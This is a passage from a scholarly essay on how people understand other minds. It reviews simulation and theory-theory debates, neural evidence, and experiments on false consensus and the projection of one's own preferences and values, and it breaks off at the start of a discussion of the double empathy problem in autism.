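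Gordon thinks the guest can do without introspection. She can imagine being the host, rather than finding out what she would do in his place. She does this rather as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" now refers to the host. Gordon also borrows an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who noticed that people usually find out whether they believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by asking whether it is bigger, not by looking inside themselves. Similarly, the guest, imagining she is the host, can ask whether the visitors are due at eight. If they are, from his point of view, then he believes that they are. Gordon calls this an ascent routine. He thinks that the guest often need not form a judgment about the host, because imagining being him is already a way of representing his state of mind.

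Peter Carruthers objects that this method works at best for beliefs. A guest can't find out whether the host wants the visitors to stay late by asking herself whether they will stay. She could ask herself whether it would be good if they stayed, but she would have to answer by the host's standards rather than her own, and the ascent routine doesn't include a way to do that.

Heal makes a more limited claim. Most people asked to predict what a friend will say 120 times 13 is would work out that it is 1,560 and assume that the friend will get it right. Morton points out in *Folk Psychology* that they don't have to think about how she multiplies. Heal believes that predicting someone's thoughts about anything means thinking about the same subject oneself. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) accepts that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires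 tend to lead to action. But she doubts that anyone has a theory detailed enough to predict from it what a particular set of beliefs and desires will lead to, so she thinks people have to work that out by thinking it through themselves.

Her claim covers only cases where one thought gives a reason for the next. If the host has taken a sleeping pill, the guest has to know what the pill does to predict how drowsy he will be, because she can't find out by imagining that she has taken one.

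An example from Morton supports Heal's view. A woman wants a small coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy a large one and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for someone else to buy one and offer to pay for half. All of these would get her what she wants, so we can't predict her choice from the general law that people do what they think will satisfy their desires. Most people would expect her to buy the coffee and leave some, because that is what they would do. A theory theorist can add that she wants to avoid the embarrassment of haggling, but the observer still has to estimate how embarrassing she would find it.

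### Starting from oneself

In the simplest kind of simulation, people assume that others believe and want the same things they do. Gordon calls this total projection, and it often works well enough because people who are doing something together are usually in much the same situation. When someone's behaviour doesn't fit this assumption, Gordon thinks people change their simulation as little as possible, which he calls the principle of least pretending.

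The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates adjustment with an election. Suppose you think candidate A is better than candidate B by any reasonable standard. If you imagine yourself in a friend's polling booth, you will vote for A. But you remember some things your friend has said, and perhaps how she dresses and what she eats, and try to imagine voting as a person like that. She might well choose B. To reach this answer, you have to keep your own opinion of A out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call quarantine.

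Keeping one's own beliefs and desires out of a simulation takes effort, and they tend to influence it anyway. Simulation theory therefore predicts that people will make self-centred mistakes, attributing their own states of mind to others too often. The curse of knowledge is one such mistake, and people also tend to overestimate how many others would make the same choices as they would. These findings are among the best evidence for simulation. A theory theorist can instead explain them by saying that people follow a false principle that others mostly think as they do. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, find simulation the simpler explanation, because a simulator starts from her own beliefs anyway and doesn't need such a principle.

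Children's mistakes are harder to explain with this theory. In a version of the marble test where a puppet called Maxi wants his chocolate, three-year-olds expect him to look where it is now. Gordon thinks this is because they have not yet learned to simulate someone whose beliefs differ from theirs. But Stich and Nichols point out that these children don't want the chocolate themselves, so they must already be using Maxi's desire to make their prediction, even though they can't yet use his belief.

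Simulation theorists can accept that children learn to pretend to have desires before they learn to pretend to have beliefs, but their theory doesn't explain why desires are easier. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that children have had both beliefs and desires of their own all along, so the delay with beliefs must come from their grasp of the concept of belief. This order at least suggests that replacing one's own desires with someone else's is not the hardest part of understanding people.

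### Where the simulator's own values come in

When someone simulates another person, her own values can affect her conclusion through the desires she starts with and how she weighs them. The desires are easier to replace. Goldman allows her to assume, until she learns otherwise, that others like what she likes, including food, love and warmth. Morton imagines a driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead. She expects the man in that car to brake and swerve, since she would. But if she knows that he hates deer more than he loves his car, she has to replace her wish to avoid a collision with a wish to cause one. She can do this without hating deer herself, but she must have learned of his hatred in some way other than simulation.

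People may not be able to imagine a desire in the sense this requires. Simulation theorists think there are imaginary desires, which affect an imagined decision much as real desires affect a real one, but other philosophers dispute this. If there are none, the driver can only suppose that the man hates deer and work out what he is likely to do, which is closer to using a theory.

It is harder to adjust for how another person weighs his desires, and his values consist largely in those weights. Suppose wine ruins the host's tablecloth, and he can either buy a new one or turn the old one over. He wants his table to look good but also wants to save money, and the guest includes both desires in her simulation. If he gives appearance a weight of 5 and thrift a weight of 3, he will buy a new cloth. If she reverses those weights, she will wrongly expect him to turn the old one over, even though she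 has attributed the right desires to him.

A simulation theorist could reply that desires vary in strength, and that the guest can imagine a strong desire for a handsome table and a weak one to save money. If her decision-making system only compares the strengths of desires, it doesn't favor any particular values. She would then need the same kind of system as the host, but not the same values.

But this requires her to know how strong his desires are, and simulation is attractive largely because it doesn't need that information. When she imagined that the bills were hers, she felt embarrassed because she cares what her friends think of her. A guest who didn't care would have felt nothing and left the bills on the table. In cases like this, a simulator's values help determine how strong the imagined desires are, so there may be no single desire that she can replace.

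The guest can correct the result afterwards. Morton notes that people simulating someone who is bad at arithmetic have to work out the right answer and then allow for his mistakes. If the guest feels no embarrassment, she can remember that the host is prouder than she is. She might also imagine something that would embarrass her as much as the bills embarrass him, such as a visitor reading her diary. Remembering his pride requires knowing something about him, and imagining the diary works only if it contains something she would hate others to see. So simulation is only part of how she can make up for differences in how people weigh things. Experiments are needed to find out how often people fail to make up for them.

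The philosopher Shaun Gallagher raises a broader form of this worry. People's motives, beliefs and desires differ so much that it is hard to see how one person's mind could be a reliable model of another's. Simulation theorists reply that people perceive and reason in very similar ways, so two people looking at the same table will see much the same things on it. They add that people do make self-centred mistakes about those who differ from them, as the theory predicts. This is a reasonable defence of simulation as an account of what people do. But people who see the same table may still disagree about what matters, and simulation theorists concede that simulation often goes wrong in such cases.

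### Does simulation need a theory after all?

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulating another person is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different.

Heal and Goldman answered that simulating a person differs from simulating a bridge. Someone who simulates a bridge needs a theory because her mind doesn't work as a bridge does. Her mind works much as other people's do, so she can simulate them by letting it run and seeing what happens. Frank Jackson replied that she must then be assuming that other people are like her, and that this general principle about human psychology is already a theory. But simulation may work because people are alike, whether or not the simulator believes they are.

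That is a good answer as long as people are alike. When they differ, as the deer-hater and the driver behind him do, the simulator's prediction will be wrong unless she knows about the difference.

A subtler version of the collapse argument starts from the theory theorists' claim that people's knowledge of minds is tacit. Davies and Heal both use a definition on which a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, something inside her plays the same part in producing her conclusions as that principle would play in an argument. Heal shows that this definition is easy to meet. Suppose a woman could disconnect her own heart, make it react as if she had climbed three flights of stairs, and use the result, 120 beats a minute, to predict someone else's heart rate. The size of her heart and the strength of its muscle would each affect many of her predictions, just as separate principles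 of cardiology would. She would therefore have a tacit theory of the heart just because she had a heart. By the same reasoning, someone who used her own mind as a model of other minds would have a tacit theory of minds.

Davies tries to distinguish simulation theory from theory theory by what the simulator imagines. If she imagines that it is about to rain, and not "I believe that it is about to rain", her thoughts are about the weather, and whatever connects them is not a theory of psychology. Heal doesn't think this is enough, because the simulator still starts from a thought about what another person believes and ends with one about what he will do. Stich and Nichols propose that simulation theory is right if people predict others with the same system that makes their own decisions, and theory theory is right if they use information stored elsewhere.

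Heal doubts that anything very important to philosophy depends on where the information is stored, but the location matters to the question of values. If the guest predicts the host with her own decision-making system, a change in what she cares about could change what she expects of him. If she stores her knowledge of him separately, she could stop caring about appearances and still predict that he will want a new tablecloth.

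### Mistakes that a simulator should not make

If people understand others by simulating them, they should be able to predict odd features of human behaviour they have never heard of, just as a model in a wind tunnel can reveal odd features of a plane that the engineer doesn't know about. Stich and Nichols describe several such features that people fail to predict. In one experiment, shoppers examined a row of identical garments and strongly preferred the ones on the right, though they denied that position had influenced them. In another, people bought one-dollar tickets for an office lottery, and the seller later tried to buy them back. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Stich asked several large classes what they would do, and almost nobody expected such a difference. Their failure makes sense if they were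 using a theory that didn't cover these cases.

Children make a mistake that is even harder to explain by simulation. A four-year-old and another person see that a box contains only chocolate nuts. Out of the other person's sight, the experimenter moves something from the box to a bag, then tells that person about the move. Four-year-olds in the other person's position work out that the bag contains a chocolate nut, but most say that the other person doesn't know what is in it. A child who simulated the other person would have all the information needed to get the right answer. Children this age seem instead to follow a rule that people know only what they have seen.

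Saxe adds that people's mistakes go in particular directions, whereas mistakes from a carelessly set-up simulation should scatter around the truth. In one of her examples, a child and an adult watch someone move a bead from a dish of red and green beads into a bag without showing which color it is. Only the child then learns that it is green. Most four-year-olds say that the adult thinks it is red. If they were simulating the adult, they should have said that the adult doesn't know, or that the adult thinks it is green if they had failed to set aside their own knowledge. Saxe thinks they follow the rule that someone who is ignorant gets things wrong.

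Short and Riggs offer a simulationist explanation. To simulate the adult, the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green. This also stops the child from answering "green", so only "red" is left. The experiment's results fit both explanations equally well.

Adults sometimes expect others to be more sensible than they are, as in Stanley Milgram's experiment. Milgram told volunteers to give a "student" what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the strongest. Fourteen psychology students at Yale read a detailed description of the experiment, and none predicted that more than 3 per cent of people would go that far. Short and Riggs suggest that the students simulated the volunteers but left out the pressure to obey, because they were sitting calmly with nobody giving them orders. That is plausible for Milgram's experiment but less so for the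 garments, since choosing tights involves little emotion. Short and Riggs also suggest that people may choose quickly and intuitively while those predicting them think slowly and carefully. But almost any mistake could be blamed on something missing from the simulation. This defence would be stronger if its supporters could say in advance which influences people will leave out.

People can also be too cynical. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and predicted their spouse's ratings. They expected their spouse to claim credit and avoid blame, but people claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones. Students who didn't know the couples were even more cynical, and 83 per cent of them explained at least one prediction by the spouses' motives, such as a wish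 to look good. The students were probably relying on this principle, because their predictions were wrong in the direction it would lead them. Short and Riggs warn, though, that people who can state a principle haven't necessarily used it.

By 2003, Nichols and Stich had softened the argument. They thought that people probably simulate when their predictions are accurate and use something else when they are not. Saxe disagrees because a theory may contain shortcuts that usually give the right answer, in which case accurate predictions would not be evidence that people were simulating.

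### Evidence from the brain

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists seemed to have found a mechanism for simulation. Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma was recording from neurons in a macaque that became active when the monkey grasped things. Between trials, some of the same neurons responded when the monkey saw an experimenter pick something up. The researchers called them mirror neurons, and later studies suggested that the human brain has a similar mechanism. In 1998, Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed that such neurons help people work out one another's goals.

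These recordings show that the neurons are active when a monkey sees an action, but not that the neurons enable it to understand what the action is for. The monkey might recognise the goal in some other way, and the mirror neurons might then help it anticipate the next movement. In its 2017 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that nobody had tested whether disrupting these neurons stops monkeys understanding actions, and that studies of people with brain damage were inconclusive. In *Simulation trouble*, Gallagher doubts that mirror neuron activity is simulation in the relevant sense, since it involves no pretence.

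Even if mirror neurons help people understand simple goals, they may not help them understand the reasons for actions. Saxe proposes a test in which a monkey watches an experimenter see an apple on a table before a screen hides it from him. Someone then removes the apple in view of the monkey, and the experimenter reaches for it. His reach makes sense only if he falsely believes the apple is still there, and it was not known whether the monkey's mirror neurons would respond. In people, thinking about beliefs mostly involves different brain regions from the mirror system. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, gives the example of a man who finds his gym closed and remembers that it is a public holiday. Nobody could have seen him forget the holiday, and he felt nothing when he forgot it, so it is hard to see what an observer could have mirrored.

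The evidence for simulation is better for emotions. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, the left anterior insula was especially active both when people smelled something foul and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. This too is only a correlation, but Huntington's disease, which can damage this mechanism, provides a further clue. People with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, though they can still see the faces well enough and know what disgust is. Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued from several such paired deficits that people recognise an emotion in a face by undergoing something like it themselves.

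However, people with Huntington's disease can still recognise disgust from visual clues other than faces. Luca Barlassina concludes that people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces but also draw on knowledge. His proposal fits the evidence, though a disease that affects much of the brain might separately damage the ability to feel disgust and the ability to recognise it. These findings also concern a quick reaction that nearly everyone has, so they don't show that a person must care about thrift to recognise that someone else does.

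### Combining the two

In 1995, *Second Thoughts on Simulation* still treated simulation and theory as incompatible, and as the only plausible explanations. Most researchers now think that people use both. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols came to think that asking which side was right was not useful.

A mixed account can explain more of the evidence, but it is less simple because people would need everything that both simulation and a theory of minds require. Gordon argued that simulation is simpler because people already have a decision-making system and need no extra store of laws about minds. Stich and Nichols reply that people would still need some way to disconnect that system, feed it pretend beliefs and interpret the results. Theory theorists, by contrast, can say that people apply their knowledge of minds using whatever they already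 use to apply their knowledge of physical objects.

Morton suggests that people combine theory and simulation. From a small core theory, they understand that others have information and aims and reason from them, but they use simulation to work out what a particular person will conclude. They also have what he calls a "how-to manual", a loose collection of tips about when simulation works and what to change. For instance, a driver knows that the man in front can see the deer but may not have noticed the car behind him. Morton admits that this is speculation and that each person might put together a different set of methods.

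Researchers still disagree about whether people rely mainly on stored knowledge or on simulation. Nichols and Stich think people rely mainly on stored knowledge and supplement it with simulation, while Goldman and Heal think people rely mainly on simulation and supplement it with stored knowledge. Even simple cases are hard to classify. An observer may know that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. If he has just found one, she can conclude without simulation that he is happy. But if he found it in his dead grandmother's coat, she would probably realise that the rule doesn't apply. She may have imagined being Jimmy to see this, so people could be using simulation even when they seem only to be applying a rule.

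Simulation theorists haven't agreed on what it would mean for simulation to be central to understanding others, either. Goldman says that people "often" simulate but declines to say how often. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggest asking how badly people would understand each other if they lost the ability to simulate, but nobody has specified how bad it would have to be for simulation to count as central.

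It is still unclear how much people rely on their own reactions to work out what someone else values, and how much on what they know about that person. A guest who has known her host for years may remember that he hates anyone to see his bills. If the host is a stranger, she may have only her own embarrassment to go on. The less she knows about him, the more her guess should resemble her own preferences.

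## How far do people project their own preferences and values?

Projection means attributing one's own knowledge, preferences or values to someone else. The people who reached for a candle that the director couldn't see were projecting knowledge. Preferences need separate tests, because a guest may know everything her host knows about a bottle of wine and still wrongly assume that he likes it as much as she does. If people use their own minds as models of others, such mistakes should be common, especially about strangers. Psychologists usually look for them by asking people how many others would choose as they do, and less often by asking what one particular person wants.

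### The sandwich board

In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who refused still got credit for taking part. After deciding, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear it.

| Sign | Agreed to wear it | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
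|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 28 of 40 | 61% | 43% |
| "Repent" | 20 of 40 | 64% | 23% |
| Both | 48 of 80 | 62% | 33% |

On average, students thought most people would make the same choice they had, whether they had agreed to the request or refused it. Another 104 students, who only imagined the request, gave very similar estimates.

Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect. People can show it without believing that they are in the majority. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would do it, but he shows the effect if he thinks the walk is less unusual than other people think it is.

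The students also judged the personalities of two people who had supposedly taken part earlier, one who had agreed and one who had refused. They drew stronger conclusions about the person who had chosen differently from them. The difference was large among students who had refused and slight among those who had agreed. People seem to see their own choice as the natural response to the situation and to explain a different choice by the other person's character. A guest who always hides her bills may therefore think a host who leaves his on the table is careless, when he may not mind who sees them.

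The effect has held up well. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found it again in 2018, according to FORRT's *The “false consensus effect”*, an entry in an atlas of replications. But the sandwich-board experiment can't show whether students' choices influenced their estimates or the other way around. A student who expected most people to wear the board may have agreed to wear it for that reason.

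### One's own choice as evidence

The percentage of students who would wear the board is a single number, so at least one of the two groups' average estimates must have been wrong. The students may still have reasoned well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people should treat their own choice as evidence about others, just as they would treat the choice of anyone else picked at random.

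Suppose a student has no idea what share of students, *p*, would wear the board, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She then finds that she is willing to wear it herself. This is more likely to happen on a campus where most people are willing, so by Bayes's rule she should give each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*. Her best estimate is the weighted average:

> ∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

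The 2 makes the weights add up to 1. Someone who would refuse should give each value a weight proportional to 1 − *p*, which leads to a lower estimate:

> ∫₀¹ p × 2(1 − p) dp = 1/3

So two students who reason perfectly and know only their own choices should give estimates that differ by 33 percentage points. The Stanford students came close to this, with averages of 62 and 33 per cent, a gap of 29 points.

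But the students also knew something about their fellow students, which should make their own choice matter less. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the general rule. If *k* people in a random sample of *n* have said yes, the best estimate of the share who would say yes is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So if two people have seen the same *n* others choose, and differ only in their own choices, their estimates should differ by 1/(*n* + 3). That is 33 percentage points if they have seen nobody else choose, 17 if they have seen three people, and only 4 if they have seen twenty.

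In everyday life, the gap can be larger than even complete ignorance would justify. The blog Data Colada describes shoppers who guessed what percentage of other shoppers had bought laundry detergent. Those who had bought some guessed 69 per cent on average, compared with 29 per cent among those who hadn't. Dawes's calculation can't easily justify this 40-point gap, since the shoppers must already have had some idea how often people buy detergent.

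### Giving oneself too much weight

Projection is clearly a mistake if people give their own choice more weight than a stranger's. Krueger and Clement tested this by describing the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asking how many people had agreed to wear the board. They then asked the students to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty.

Before hearing about anyone else, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After both groups heard that twenty out of twenty people had agreed, their average estimates should have differed by about 4 points, but they still differed by 15, at 67 and 52 per cent.

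Both figures were also far too low. By Krueger and Clement's rule, someone who has seen twenty out of twenty people agree should expect about 95 per cent of the rest to agree. Another 97 students imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row from an urn, then estimated that only 84 per cent of the chips in it were blue. After a single blue chip, three quarters of them still said 50 per cent. People seem to learn too little from samples in general, but not from their own choices. Some of the students may also have doubted that twenty people met by chance were a fair sample, which would have given them a reason to keep relying on their own choice.

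In a second experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and told each of them how another student, chosen at random, had answered. If the two answers differed, they should have roughly cancelled out. But students who agreed with the statement, and learned that the other student disagreed, estimated that 59 per cent of people would agree, while those in the opposite position estimated 47 per cent. Overall, the students' own answers influenced their estimates more than twice as much as the other person's did. The students also expected the other person to project, and by about the right amount, but they didn't correct their own estimates.

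Warnings don't seem to reduce projection either. In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. One statement was about liking the sort of work a forest ranger does. Students who agreed with it guessed that 46 per cent of people would agree, and the others guessed 27 per cent. The true figure was 51 per cent. Some students had first read an explanation of the bias, some saw the right answer after every guess, and some had both. None of this reduced projection, though seeing the answers made their guesses a little more accurate.

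Projection still helped these students. Their estimates were only weakly related to the true figures, and the relation disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Most people are in the majority more often than not, so their own answers are a reasonable guide to other people's. But students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with typical ones. They apparently didn't know how unusual they were, so they couldn't tell that projection would mislead them.

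The economists Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, doubt that people regard their own choices as special. They put 128 students into groups of four and asked each student whether to hold a lottery. Every "yes" took two euros from each member of the group and gave ten euros to one of them at random. Students then guessed how many of the twelve people in three other groups had said yes, and earned 15 euros for an exact answer.

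Some students saw how many lotteries their own group had chosen. All four members of a group then had the same information, so those who had said yes should have made the same guesses as those who had said no. Instead, they gave their own choice too little weight, the opposite of the false consensus effect. Other students saw only how much money they had ended up with. Someone who had said yes and now had 16 euros could work out that exactly one other person had said yes, because she had started with ten, paid for two lotteries and won one. Few seem to have realised this, and the false consensus effect returned.

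Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people rely on themselves because they overlook other information, not because they think themselves more representative. This explains their own results well but is harder to apply to Krueger and Clement's students, who read about the twenty others in plain words. Those students, however, had no money at stake and were imagining the sample. In everyday life, the two explanations often lead to the same result. For example, a guest knows what she would like, but may have to think back over several dinners to work out what her host likes.

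The wording of a question can also affect how much people project. According to *Support Models of Social Projection*, people find more evidence for the option they prefer, and they discount the other options too heavily when these are lumped together. They project considerably less when those options are listed separately. A guest who loves chocolate cake may therefore overestimate its popularity when the alternative is "some other dessert", but less so when the alternatives include apple pie, lemon tart and ice cream.

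### Knowing the choice but not how strongly someone feels

A guest who sees her host choose tea over coffee doesn't have to guess which he prefers, but she may still project her own feelings when she guesses how much he likes tea or whether he can stand coffee.

In *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky (2013) studied projection before the 2008 American presidential election by asking voters to rate Barack Obama and John McCain, and then to estimate how each candidate's supporters would rate the two men. One group was 72 students who supported Obama and could earn up to eight dollars for accurate estimates. Another was 351 registered voters from across the country, 153 of whom answered again after the first televised debate.

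The voters knew that the other side preferred the other candidate, so they could not simply assume that its supporters shared their ratings. Instead, they projected the pattern of their ratings. Obama supporters who liked Obama more believed that McCain supporters liked McCain more, and those who had some respect for McCain believed that McCain's supporters had some respect for Obama. For example, a woman who gave Obama nine points and McCain six would tend to expect McCain's supporters to rate McCain very highly and think fairly well of Obama. If she had given McCain only one point, she would tend to expect them to loathe Obama.

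Orhun and Urminsky found the same pattern in choices between products. In two further experiments, they changed how much people liked the options, and people's estimates of others' ratings changed too. These experiments are better evidence than the sandwich-board study that people's own feelings influence their view of others.

These results suggest that learning what someone chose corrects only part of the projection. The guest now knows which option he prefers, but she still estimates how strongly he prefers it from the strength of her own preferences. Simulation theorists should expect this, just as they expect her to judge his embarrassment about unpaid bills by her own.

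People also misjudge how strongly others value something when their circumstances differ. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) found that owners of an object overestimate what buyers will offer for it, and buyers underestimate what owners will ask. The two sides' prices can differ even if their tastes are the same, because owning something tends to make people want more money for it.

People sometimes project an impulse that they didn't act on. In *Self-other differences in social mindfulness* (Simão and Mata, 2023), 77 students imagined choosing an object before a stranger did. If the objects were two green apples and a red one, for example, taking the red one counted as selfish because it left the stranger no choice of colour. The students made the selfish choice 59 per cent of the time and predicted that other people would make it 64 per cent of the time.

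In a second experiment, 121 students also reported how torn they had felt. Those who left the stranger a choice had felt more torn than those who didn't (3.2 versus 2.5 on a nine-point scale). The more torn they felt, the fewer people they expected to choose as they had. Simão and Mata think considerate people notice their own temptation to be selfish and assume others will give in to it. If so, a host who reluctantly leaves the last slice of cake for his guest may expect her to take it without a thought.

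The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The difference in the first experiment was barely statistically significant, and participants did not receive real apples. The link between feeling torn and expecting disagreement comes from an analysis that pooled all the choices, including the selfish ones. Feeling torn may simply make people less confident that others will agree with them, whatever they chose.

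### Learning what someone likes

If people project their own preferences onto others only because they lack information, they should project less as they get to know someone. In an experiment that tested this, 31 hungry volunteers said how much they would pay for each of 40 snacks. They then tried to learn which snack another person had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, and after every guess a box appeared around one of the snacks, marking the right answer four times out of five.

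The volunteers learned more easily when the other person shared their taste, guessing more accurately and more quickly, especially at the start. By the last ten rounds they had stopped improving, but they still made more mistakes when the other person's taste differed.

The researchers explained this with a model in which a volunteer's own preferences have two effects. They set her first belief about what the other person likes, and this influence fades as she sees more answers. They also bias each of her responses slightly towards her own favourite, and this bias doesn't fade. So a volunteer who likes chocolate may still sometimes press the button for it, even when she knows her partner prefers crisps.

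The researchers then gave the same task to thirty other people without telling them that the answers were anyone's preferences. These participants' own tastes influenced their answers in much the same way. The lasting errors may therefore have little to do with how people understand minds, and people may just find it easier to pick something they like.

One important difference between the groups was that volunteers who knew they were predicting a person did better on their first guesses, apparently because they considered what most people like. Nine in ten participants would pay more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, so even someone who preferred Polo Fruits would usually be right to guess that another person preferred the Twix.

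In computer simulations, learners with this bias did better overall than learners without it, but by less than one percentage point. The gain on the first guess could be larger, at about seven points, for a learner who used her own preferences as a starting belief. The bias became a disadvantage when the researchers made the two people's tastes unrelated. It is therefore sensible to start from one's own preferences among people who are broadly alike.

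People can also make good use of preferences opposite to their own. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 participants first learned which foods two other people liked, one with tastes similar to their own and one with dissimilar tastes. The participants then watched both people play slot machines that paid out food, without seeing what came out, and sometimes chose a machine themselves. To get a food they liked, they had to work out what each machine contained from the choices of someone who might dislike that food.

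Participants found the machine that was best for them equally often whichever person they had watched, though they chose the worst machine more often after watching the person whose tastes differed from theirs. Activity in a region near the front of the brain tracked how good each choice was for the person they were watching, and the researchers found no region that tracked how good it was for the participant. This is a clear case of people modelling a preference they don't have. But the participants had already learned both people's tastes and shown that they remembered them, so they didn't need to guess.

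People often learn from others whose tastes are similar to theirs but not the same, as when they read restaurant reviews. Neuroscience News' *How Social Learning Guides Decisions When Preferences Differ* describes an experiment by Alexandra Witt and colleagues in which people played an online game in groups of four. Each player had a slightly different goal and could see how the others were doing. Players used the others' discoveries to help decide where to look, but trusted them less than their own. They seem to have allowed for the difference in goals instead of assuming that what was good for one player was equally good for another.

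Getting to know someone can also change a person's own preferences. If a guest thinks her host shares her taste in wine, she may have projected her taste onto him or picked up his. Researchers can't tell which happened if they measure preferences only once, after people have met. *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* separates the two processes by comparing models in which people do one, the other, both or neither.

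### People who seem different

People project more onto some groups than others. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, people overestimated how many others shared their answers when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging a group they didn't belong to. Krueger later wrote that it is "as if people treat members of out-groups as members of different species".

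Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people project more onto those who seem similar to them and rely more on stereotypes for those who seem different. A guest who sees her host as much like herself will probably consider what she would want in his place. If he is a retired general forty years older than she is, she may rely instead on her ideas about old soldiers. Those ideas can help if they are roughly true, but they may be less accurate than projection if, for example, the general loves the same loud music she does.

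Orhun and Urminsky's study of voters complicates this account. Supporters of a rival candidate are an obvious example of people who seem different, yet voters projected onto them the relation between their own feelings and their choice. They apparently thought of their opponents as people who had made up their minds in the same way but reached a different conclusion. Earlier theories had predicted that people might assume the other side had the opposite feelings to their own, project their own ratings weakly, or not project at all.

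Similarity can therefore mean having the same preferences or having preferences that work in the same way. A guest may correctly see that her host wants entirely different things than she does, but still assume that he wants them for the same sort of reason, or that he minds as much as she would when he doesn't get them.

### Tastes, attitudes and values

Most of these experiments concern tastes, opinions or choices in unusual situations. Values are more lasting and general, and people may project them to a different extent. In one study, Ross and colleagues asked 80 students to describe themselves on a wide range of points and estimate how many college students would say the same, and found that projection varied a good deal.

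| Description | Average estimate by those it fitted | Average estimate by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers brown bread to white | 53% | 37% |
| Supports women's liberation | 57% | 33% |
| Is politically left of centre | 60% | 58% |
| Expects a woman on the Supreme Court within ten years | 63% | 35% |
| Plays tennis once a week | 33% | 30% |

The estimates differed in the expected direction for 32 of the 34 descriptions, but only about half of the differences were even moderately convincing statistically. Supporting women's liberation, the description closest to a value, produced a large gap, but being left of centre produced almost none, perhaps because students could easily see which way their campus leaned.

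Other research does show projection in political groups. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* found, in a sample of 1,005 people, that liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how far their own group agreed with them, conservatives the most and liberals the least. But people with different values can give the same political answer, as Schwartz warned about survey questions.

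Evidence about morality goes back to 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating expected more of it from others. This links what people do to what they expect others to do, but it doesn't show that they project their values, because a student who cheats may believe that cheating is wrong. The students who took the red apple may likewise have cared about strangers but thought that the colour of an apple didn't matter.

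Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* gives a theoretical reason to expect people to project values. It points out that Dawes's argument applies to ideas of fairness as well as tastes. People in the same culture tend to have similar ideas about what is fair, so someone in a new situation can reasonably treat her own reaction as a clue to theirs. Vanberg adds that people in a minority should stop doing this once they have seen how others behave.

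However, other people's values may be harder to learn than their taste in snacks. The volunteers in the snack experiment got an answer every few seconds. A guest may know her host for years before she sees him choose between saving money and impressing his friends, and even then she has to work out which value decided it. Without such evidence, her own values could influence her view of him for a long time. But people argue openly about religion and politics, so they may be more aware that others differ from them on these than on bread.

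To test directly how far people project their values, researchers could ask them to predict how someone they know ranks thrift, honesty, reputation and other values, then compare the predictions with that person's ranking and the predictors' own. None of these experiments did this. They give good evidence that people project their tastes and opinions, and some evidence that people project the strength of their feelings. How far people project their values is much less certain, particularly when they know the other person well.

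## Can people read those who value different things?

If people had to share someone's values to work out that person's goals, they would fail to understand anyone whose values were different. If they instead start from their own values and correct for the difference, they should be slower and make more mistakes with such people, but still understand them much of the time. The closest thing to a test comes from people who care little about others, from historians writing about the distant past, and from autistic and non-autistic people, who often misunderstand each other. Not all the misunderstandings in these cases come from a difference in values, so it is important to ask what differs in each case.

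### The double empathy problem

Autistic people often find it hard to tell what non-autistic people are thinking, and many psychologists have explained this as a deficit in theory of mind. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012) argues that when two people experience the world very differently, each has trouble understanding the other, so the problem lies in their interaction rather than in one person's mind. He calls this the double empathy problem. Autistic people face such breakdowns constantly, while non-autistic people find them unusual. Milton suggests that many autistic people have learned more about non-autistic people than non-autistic people have about them, because they have to get by in a mostly non-autistic society.

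Milton's essay contains no data, but other researchers have used it to predict that autistic and non-autistic people will each read members of their own group better than members of the other. So far, experiments have confirmed this more often for non-autistic people than for autistic people.

In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two cardboard triangles around a table with magnets, so that the triangles seemed to coax, mock, seduce or surprise each other. Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults watched 48 of these animations and rated from 1 to 50 how well each of the four words fitted. Each person's score was their rating for the right word minus their average rating for the three wrong ones, so guessing would give a score of about zero.

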